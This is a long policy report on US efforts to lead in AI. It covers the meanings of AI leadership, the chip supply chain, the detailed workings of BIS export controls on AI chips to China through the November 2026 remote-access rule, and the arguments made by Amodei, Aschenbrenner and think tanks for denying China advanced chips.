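# American leadership in AI and the national interest: export controls, research funding and the race with China

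## What AI leadership means and what it depends on

American leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) is a declared aim of US policy. The government wants American companies and laboratories to stay ahead of those in other countries, above all China, in building and using the technology. Administrations of both parties have pursued that aim with export restrictions, research money and subsidies, and have said it serves the national interest. This raises the questions of what the United States would be first at and whether being first would make it safer or better off, which political speeches tend to treat as a single question.

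Most of the debate about AI leadership is about who leads in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A country's lead in this sense is how many months earlier its best models reach a given level of ability than another country's do. Researchers disagree about the size of the American lead. Officials have also used "leadership" to mean other things, and their meaning has shifted over the past five years.

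### Leadership as an official aim

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through a 2018 defence bill, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In March 2021, twenty months before the release of ChatGPT, the commissioners published *The Final Report* and presented it as a strategy for winning the AI era. They urged Congress to spend billions of dollars on AI and wrote that the country "must win the AI competition" with China (The Washington Times, 2021).

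Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the aim more specific in September 2022. The United States had long followed a "sliding scale", as he called it, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Rivals could therefore buy better technology as American technology improved. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said this approach would no longer apply to foundational technologies, such as advanced memory chips and logic chips, which do the calculating. He called instead for "as large of a lead as possible". Chips are only one ingredient of AI, and a lead in chips may not become a lead in models. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department issued its first broad restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

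The Trump administration widened the aim again in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), headed "Winning the Race", commits the country to "global dominance" in AI and compares the contest to the space race. In its introduction, three officials assert without argument that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. By "ecosystem" they mean everything from chips to models to applications, with allies building on American products. The plan also calls for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, so it includes policies both to spread American technology and to withhold it.

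The comparison with the space race is flawed because everyone can recognise a moon landing as a finishing line, and nobody has named an equivalent for AI. After leaving office, Sullivan himself argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its technological rivalry with China.

### Four meanings of leadership

Leading in AI may mean having the best models, the most computing power, the widest use at home or the largest share of the world market. These go together less often than one might expect.

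The most common statistic on models is how many each country produces. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The models are hand-picked, and can be included for their historical importance or citations as well as their performance. The count gives a fair idea of each country's output but is a poor guide to which country has the best model or how many months ahead it is.

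Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States by October 2026, against about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of the American lead in compute therefore belongs to five companies with shareholders and foreign customers, rather than to the government.

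The United States lags in AI adoption. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 31.3% of working-age Americans used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, which placed the country 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%. A country can thus hold most of the world's AI compute and still have an adoption rate less than half that of the leader.

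The exact rank deserves little weight. Microsoft infers usage from anonymised data on its own products, then adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. It counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day. Denmark, Germany and Poland are all within half a percentage point of the United States. The gap between the United States and the Emirates is too wide to be explained by these details. The ranking is of little help in assessing the race with China, because coverage of parts of China is thin, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes.

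American firms are far ahead in the world AI market by revenue. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue doesn't measure how widely models are used. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and a free model can spread widely while earning its developer very little. The White House says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard in some areas of business and research worldwide.

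### The national interests at stake

Advocates of American leadership in AI cite at least four national interests. The first is military security, the ability to deter or defeat an adversary and to know what it is planning. The second is economic strength, which covers growth, jobs and the income of American firms. The third is protection from harm caused by AI systems that fail or that criminals and hostile states misuse, whichever country built them. The fourth is political freedom, citizens' ability to speak, organise and vote without AI-driven surveillance or censorship by a foreign government or their own.

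Each interest depends on a different kind of leadership. Economic strength depends heavily on adoption. The online summary of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* says it is ultimately "the uses of technology" that create growth and jobs. The full plan identifies slow adoption in large, established organisations, such as those in healthcare, as today's bottleneck. If that is right, the United States could keep the best models in the world and still miss much of the economic gain. Military security depends more on the quality of models and the supply of compute, but a new capability is still of little use until the armed forces adopt it. The plan therefore asks the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing their own use of AI with that of rival states.

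Two interests, political freedom and safety from accidents, depend heavily on what the leading country does with its lead. A better model does not by itself protect anyone from accidents, and it protects political freedom only if the people who control it choose to respect that freedom.

The interests can also conflict, and much of the disagreement over how to lead is about which should come first. Selling advanced chips to China earns money for American firms but may add to the computing power available to the Chinese military. A company that delays a release to test it more thoroughly lowers the risk of an accident but gives up part of its lead. The action plan encourages open-weight models and also aims to keep malicious actors from misusing American technology. These goals conflict because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The plan also promises to protect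 free speech, but it tells federal agencies to buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias", which leaves officials to judge what counts as bias.

### The inputs to a frontier model

To train a frontier model, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations over a large body of text, code and images, adjusting the model's parameters until it predicts and responds well. This takes chips to do the calculations, electricity to power them, data to learn from, research ideas that determine how much each calculation adds to the model's ability, and skilled people to put these together.

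The chips pass through several countries on their way to a data centre. Nvidia, a Californian company whose products make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, designs its processors but does not make them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch firm and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to each processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Korean firms make most of this memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market and Samsung 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures that SamMobile (2026) reported. The American firm Micron is the other leading producer. Specialists such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States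 then package and test the finished parts.

American dominance in compute therefore rests on factories that are mostly outside the United States. Stanford HAI calls TSMC a single point of dependency, although the company began operating an American expansion in 2025. China's position is weaker still. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply, and that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is one obstacle that Chinese industry is working to overcome. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking a more general type of memory called DRAM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows that the Chinese firm CXMT raised its share of the DRAM market from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, but selling more ordinary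 DRAM does not mean that the firm is close to mastering high-bandwidth memory.

The world's supply of AI compute also grows quickly. Stanford HAI puts the total at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, up from 6.9 million a year earlier. About 60% of the world's AI compute was therefore less than a year old. At that pace, a country's share would shrink within a year or two if it lost access to new chips, however large its existing stock.

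American officials worry more about their country's supply of electricity than about any other input to AI. AI data centres worldwide had a power capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York state. Chips account for about two-fifths of that, and cooling, networking and other equipment account for the rest. According to the White House, American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. Data centres need a power supply nearby, so the United States cannot cover a shortage by importing electricity from Taiwan or Korea, as it can with chips.

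Developers get training data from the public web, from archives whose owners sell access, and increasingly from AI systems themselves. Stanford HAI cites Epoch AI's projection that developers will run out of new human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Some have begun to pay for text they cannot collect freely. In May 2025, Amazon licensed the content of the *New York Times* for training. Machine-written text has so far been more useful for refining trained models than for replacing human text in their initial training. Much of the public web is open to developers in both the United States and China, so the two countries differ less clearly in their access to data than in their access to chips.

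Research ideas come from universities and, increasingly, from companies, which produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while academia alone produced one. The United States and China are close in research, and the trend favours China. Stanford HAI attributes 64 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2021 to the United States and 33 to China; for 2024 the figures are 46 and 41. China also received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, against 12% for the United States, but American patents drew over half of all later citations to AI patents between 2010 and 2024, which suggests that patent counts overstate China's position. A country cannot easily keep research ideas to itself, because competitors can read published papers. Companies have responded by publishing less, and the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models withheld their training code.

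The United States had about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in 2025, more than four times as many as India, the next country on Stanford HAI's list. The data leave out China, so they don't show whether it has more than the United States. The same data show that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

The federal government has a different policy instrument for almost every input. Export controls apply to chips and the machines that make them. They require a government licence before a listed good, software or technology goes to a given country or user. Federal research grants support ideas, visas target people, and faster permits for power plants and transmission lines target electricity. Data is the only input without a major federal policy of its own, though there are plans to build better scientific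 datasets. In his 2022 speech, Sullivan presented several of these instruments as parts of one strategy. Alongside the call for a larger lead in chips, he cited the $52 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act provided for semiconductor manufacturing and research, and a rule that let highly accomplished scientists apply for residence without an employer to sponsor them.

Grants, visas and power lines are meant to widen a lead by speeding up the United States, and they take years to have an effect. Export controls are meant to do so by slowing China down, and they can begin to work as soon as shipments stop. The controls also depend unusually heavily on other governments, because Taiwanese companies make the chips, Dutch companies the lithography machines, and Korean companies most of the stacked memory.

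## How American export controls on AI chips work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips need a licence to leave the United States and, in many cases, to move between two other countries. It issued its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and has revised them every year since, loosening some rules and tightening others. In January 2026 BIS opened a route for selling China Nvidia's H200 chip, which it had almost entirely barred until then. Ten months later it restricted Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad.

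### From statute to licence

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of a defence bill. The act lets the government list controlled items and require licences to export them. BIS is exempt from having to publish a draft or invite comments before a new rule takes effect, and it cited this exemption for the H200 rule in the Federal Register (2026). An administration can therefore change chip policy, or reverse its predecessor's changes, within days and without a vote in Congress.

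Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Controlled items have a number on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. BIS also sorts countries into groups. The most important group for AI is D:5, the more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China, but Macau is outside the group, so BIS names it separately in each rule. The Entity List identifies particular companies and organisations that need a licence even for goods that others in the same country can buy without one.

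An exporter that needs a licence may still be granted one. BIS publishes a review policy for each kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under "case-by-case review", they start with no fixed answer. The H200 needed a licence for China both before and after January 2026, when BIS changed the review policy for those applications.

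TSMC makes nearly all AI chips in Taiwan, so controls that covered only goods leaving American ports would have little effect on them. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to foreign-made chips that meet two tests. First, the chip must be the product of certain American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is. Advanced AI chips almost always meet this test, because every leading chip factory uses American tools and design software. Second, the chip must be going to a destination or company that the rule covers. Anyone shipping a chip that meets both tests needs an American licence, just as they would if it came from the United States.

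The law also applies to a chip after its first sale. A "reexport" is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer" is a change of user or use within a foreign country. Both can need a licence, so a Malaysian company that bought its servers lawfully may still need the US government's permission to pass them on.

### How BIS scores a chip

BIS limits chips by performance because a manufacturer could escape a ban on a named chip with a new name and a small redesign. BIS's main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent each number.

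Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it performs half as many operations, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length puts chips designed for short, quick calculations on the same scale as those built for longer ones. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. Nvidia also advertises nearly 4,000 trillion operations per second for the H100, but that speed is possible only when the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, and BIS disregards it.

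| Nvidia chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | about 5,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H20 | 296 | about 2,400 | Designed to fall below the 2023 limits; licence needed since April 2025 |
| H100 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H200 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
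| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

TPP does not measure how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which matters a great deal when a trained model is answering users. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP but somewhat faster memory, so it is poor for training large models but fairly good for running them. BIS's January 2026 rule addressed this by adding a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

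### Tightening from 2022 to 2024

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 for calculating speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Chinese companies could buy the new chips without a licence for about a year.

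In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test, so that any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips that were each below the TPP limit. The rule extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just under the new limits.

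The same rules restricted the machines China would need to make such chips itself. From October 2022, American companies needed a licence to supply equipment to Chinese factories making advanced logic or memory chips, and American citizens needed one to help run them. These controls had a gap because the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries introduced their own controls in 2023, after months of American pressure.

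In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment to its controls, and wrote new foreign direct product rules to cover tools made abroad. On the same day it added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. The memory control mainly affected the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, and was aimed at Huawei and other Chinese designers of AI chips.

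### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to extend the system to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could keep buying chips almost freely, and countries under an arms embargo remained barred. The rest, more than 120 countries, would each be limited to 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with larger amounts for data-centre operators that met the bureau's security conditions.

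The rule also imposed the first American export control on model weights, the trained parameters that a company could copy and send abroad in a file. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Open-weight models were exempt because anyone can already download them.

None of this took effect in practice. Chip companies objected to losing sales, and allied governments objected to being ranked. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to begin, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. But BIS did not repeal the rule, and the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to issue guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as the legal note *BIS confirms advanced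 chip license requirements* (2026) explains.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration at first restricted chip sales to China more tightly than its predecessor had. In April 2025 it informed Nvidia by letter that the H20 would need a licence. This stopped sales, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and orders. But in July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, and few sales followed.

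In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and that the US government would take 25%. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

Taking a share of export revenue is legally awkward because the 2018 act forbids charging a fee for a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the administration used an import tariff instead. It requires an independent laboratory to test the chips in the United States before they go to China, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the country, and the government collects the 25% tariff at the border.

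BIS set out the other conditions in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, do not. The exporter must certify that American customers will not face delays and that the order will not take up factory capacity needed for them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to American users. The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

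The new policy applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same chip for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still presume denial. BIS presumably reasoned that direct sales to China are easier to supervise, though this makes the policy more lenient for chips inside China than for chips Chinese companies use abroad.

Washington then approved buyers faster than chips were delivered. It cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). American reluctance does not seem to have been the main obstacle by then. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed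 up approvals. Yet in July a US trade official described deliveries to China and Hong Kong combined as "very few".

Most of the delay was in China, where the government wants companies to buy domestic chips and customs officers were stopping the H200s. In August Beijing began to grant import licences one by one, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In mid-September Stan still described Chinese customs as blocking the licensed chips.

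Nvidia's accounts show that the trade was larger than these reports suggested. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At around $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, slightly more than one approved buyer's full allowance. She said Nvidia had since stopped shipping them and had left further sales out of its forecast. She gave no reason, and it is unclear whether Washington, Beijing or Nvidia ended the trade.

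### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent advanced chips that they could not buy. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The customer receives only the results, and the chip never moves. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When BIS issued these opinions, few people rented the equivalent of a supercomputer. By 2026, Chinese AI developers could do so in data centres across Southeast Asia.

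The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, partly ends that. It refers throughout to "super intelligence" (SI), the term an executive order has substituted for artificial intelligence, but the chips are the same. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

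BIS regulated the delivery of chips to data centres rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS will review applications case by case.

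The threshold is easier to picture in chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The remote-access threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its December 2024 model, V3, took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. On 760 H100s, the training would have taken about five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence to run a service or train a modest model, but not to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The 75,000 H200s that Washington allowed a single Chinese buyer to purchase directly are nearly a hundred times the remote-access threshold, though those sales also need a licence.

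According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as one system. Operators therefore cannot stay under the limit simply by splitting a cluster between buildings. Under that definition, a customer that rented a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators may well escape the rule. The law firm advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and how BIS counts sites together.

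The licence requirement also applies when an existing data centre changes its customers. An operator that bought chips to serve Indonesian banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company above the threshold needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The usual allowance for foreign-made equipment with only a small share of American parts does not apply.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The limits of this exemption could be hard to enforce, because the same chips can also train language models and data centre operators do not always know what their tenants are running.

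Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that controlled chips could reach a buyer or country without a licence for them. The requirement applies whoever the final customer is, unless it is a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Amazon can therefore keep building in Malaysia without the licence for each delivery that a Malaysian competitor would need. The Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list, and BIS threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

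**Deadlines.** Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A pending application may not be enough, and those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about whether some past rentals were lawful "contestable", which is understandable given the bureau's own earlier opinions. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. This is an interim final rule, so it applies in the meantime, and BIS may amend it afterwards.

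Since January 2025, chip factories and packaging firms have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the presumption to stop designers from ordering AI chips from foreign factories under a false description. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut it when the designer or its parent company is located in a country subject to licence requirements. Designers can apply for approved status until 31 December 2026, a deadline that BIS (2026) set in April.

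BIS removed most of the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the worldwide licence requirement, the national limits and the control on model weights. The United States now has no export control aimed specifically at the weights of advanced models. A few parts of the rule remain, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Most countries outside the D groups and the five named ones can again buy AI chips without a licence, unless the chips are for a Chinese company or a data centre that serves one above the threshold.

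### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to put parts of the system into statute because BIS can easily reverse its own rules. Three such bills were pending in early December 2026.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 law to cover the use of controlled items over a network. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. Its aim overlaps with the November rule's, but it would let BIS regulate the rental itself. At present, BIS can require a licence only for a shipment or transfer of chips, and a court could still be asked whether a change of tenant counts as one.

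The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location and would require exporters to report signs that a chip had been diverted. The bill is a response to smuggling, since BIS has few ways to check whether buyers keep chips where their licences allow.

The MATCH Act would press allies, above all the Netherlands and Japan, to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, it would extend American controls to their companies' machines. Dutch and Japanese firms would bear much of the cost.

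Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

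## The case for leading by denying China advanced chips

Supporters of tighter chip controls disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how long the controls must hold and what the United States should do with the time it gains. Most of them still rely on the same four premises and conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will give the countries that have it great military and economic power.
2. The first country to have it can set the terms on which others use it.
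3. An authoritarian government in that position would be worse for Americans, and for most other people, than a democratic one.
4. Compute is the input to advanced AI that China most lacks.
5. The United States should therefore withhold compute from China.

A person can fear a Chinese lead in AI and still oppose denying China advanced chips, for example because they expect a ban to push China to make better chips itself.

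### Why being first would matter

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has defended this reasoning in a series of essays since 2024. The AI he has in mind would outperform nearly everyone at nearly all intellectual work and run as millions of copies. He calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he imagines 100 million such geniuses, with ten million each working on military strategy, weapons research, drone manufacture and intelligence. He writes that a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War.

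Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears an authoritarian lead in AI because, he argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), AI would remove this limit on their power. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and a model that read all electronic messages could list everyone who disagreed with the government. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) because China combines the world's second-best AI with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. He adds that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

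The premise about compute is the most concrete. *2028* (2026), a policy paper Anthropic published in May, acknowledges that China has talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but argues that it cannot make enough chips. The paper cites a comparison of company plans in which Huawei's output falls to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Washington has no such control over how many engineers China trains or how many power stations it builds.

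### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually be better off giving up the contest and taking the same offer. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

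Three months later, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at a much lower reported cost. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed or no longer mattered. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), replied that cheaper training makes chips more valuable. If a new technique halves the cost of reaching a given level of ability, developers keep spending the same amount to get a better model, because the better model is worth so much more. China can therefore get more ability than before from each chip it obtains.

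Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, there would be two leading powers, and he thought China might then pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, some bought before they were banned and some probably smuggled. Amodei thought that the controls were never meant to stop quantities that small, and that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but not a hundred billion.

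By that measure, licensed sales are a bigger threat to the policy than smuggling. The Chinese companies that Washington cleared to buy H200s could together have bought about 750,000 of them, fifteen times DeepSeek's reported stock. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published eleven days after the BIS rule on H200s, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He also argued that the controls need not last for ever, because China is several years behind in making frontier chips in large numbers and he expects the decisive period to fall within those years.

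Amodei's later proposals put more weight on alliances. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let countries that are not natural allies join the coalition if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Members would share chips freely. He also endorsed the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review chip sales to China much as it reviews arms sales. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he published an essay in September 2026 that called for the AI industry to slow down and for Washington to stop selling China powerful chips. He sees no conflict between the two. When ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, asked him in February 2025 how he reconciled export controls with his warnings about a race, he said the two "aren't really opposed", because his concern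 was a race between equals.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he is more confident than Amodei about the value of a lead but less confident that chips will secure it.

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner expects AI researchers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have a similar effect. He thinks such a lead would probably be enough to disable an enemy's nuclear forces.

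He doubted that a shortage of chips would keep China out of the contest. Chinese factories could already make chips with features as small as those in Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version cost only two to three times as much for the same performance. He expected electricity to become the tighter limit on the largest data centres, and in a decade China had added generating capacity roughly equal to the United States' total. He also attributed at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, which a spy could steal from a poorly guarded American laboratory. He welcomed the export controls but considered security at the laboratories more urgent.

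Huawei's small output suggests that Aschenbrenner overestimated how quickly China could make chips at scale, at least up to 2026. He also expected Washington to become stricter as AI improved, but it loosened export controls, as Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Dubach finds the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

The two men also differ on when to bargain with Beijing. Amodei would keep an offer open and make it more attractive over time. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous uses. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He would use the threat of restricting trade to obtain an agreement under which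 both countries slow down. Under that plan, the United States would have to be willing to stop denying China chips in return for a deal.

### The case in Congress and the think tanks

Many supporters of the controls make a narrower case that doesn't depend on forecasts of superintelligence. They argue that chips that train chatbots can also help to plan operations, find weaknesses in software and analyse intelligence, so selling them to a military rival is unwise even if AI progresses slowly. This helps explain why the Remote Access Security Act passed the House with only 22 votes against it, since probably few of its supporters shared Aschenbrenner's expectations.

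*The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". This charge of inconsistency applies to any administration that calls the race vital and then licenses chip sales to China.

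The narrower case, that chips are merely useful to the Chinese military, is easier to accept, but it supports no more than weighing the harm of each sale against the revenue lost by blocking it and the risk of speeding up China's own chip industry. Only a much larger danger would justify blocking sales almost regardless of those drawbacks.

### How a lead in chips could compound

The two cases become more alike if AI takes over AI research. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), describe this possibility, known as recursive self-improvement, as central to the current debate about American technology controls. The idea is that a modest lead in chips could grow by itself into a large lead in AI ability.

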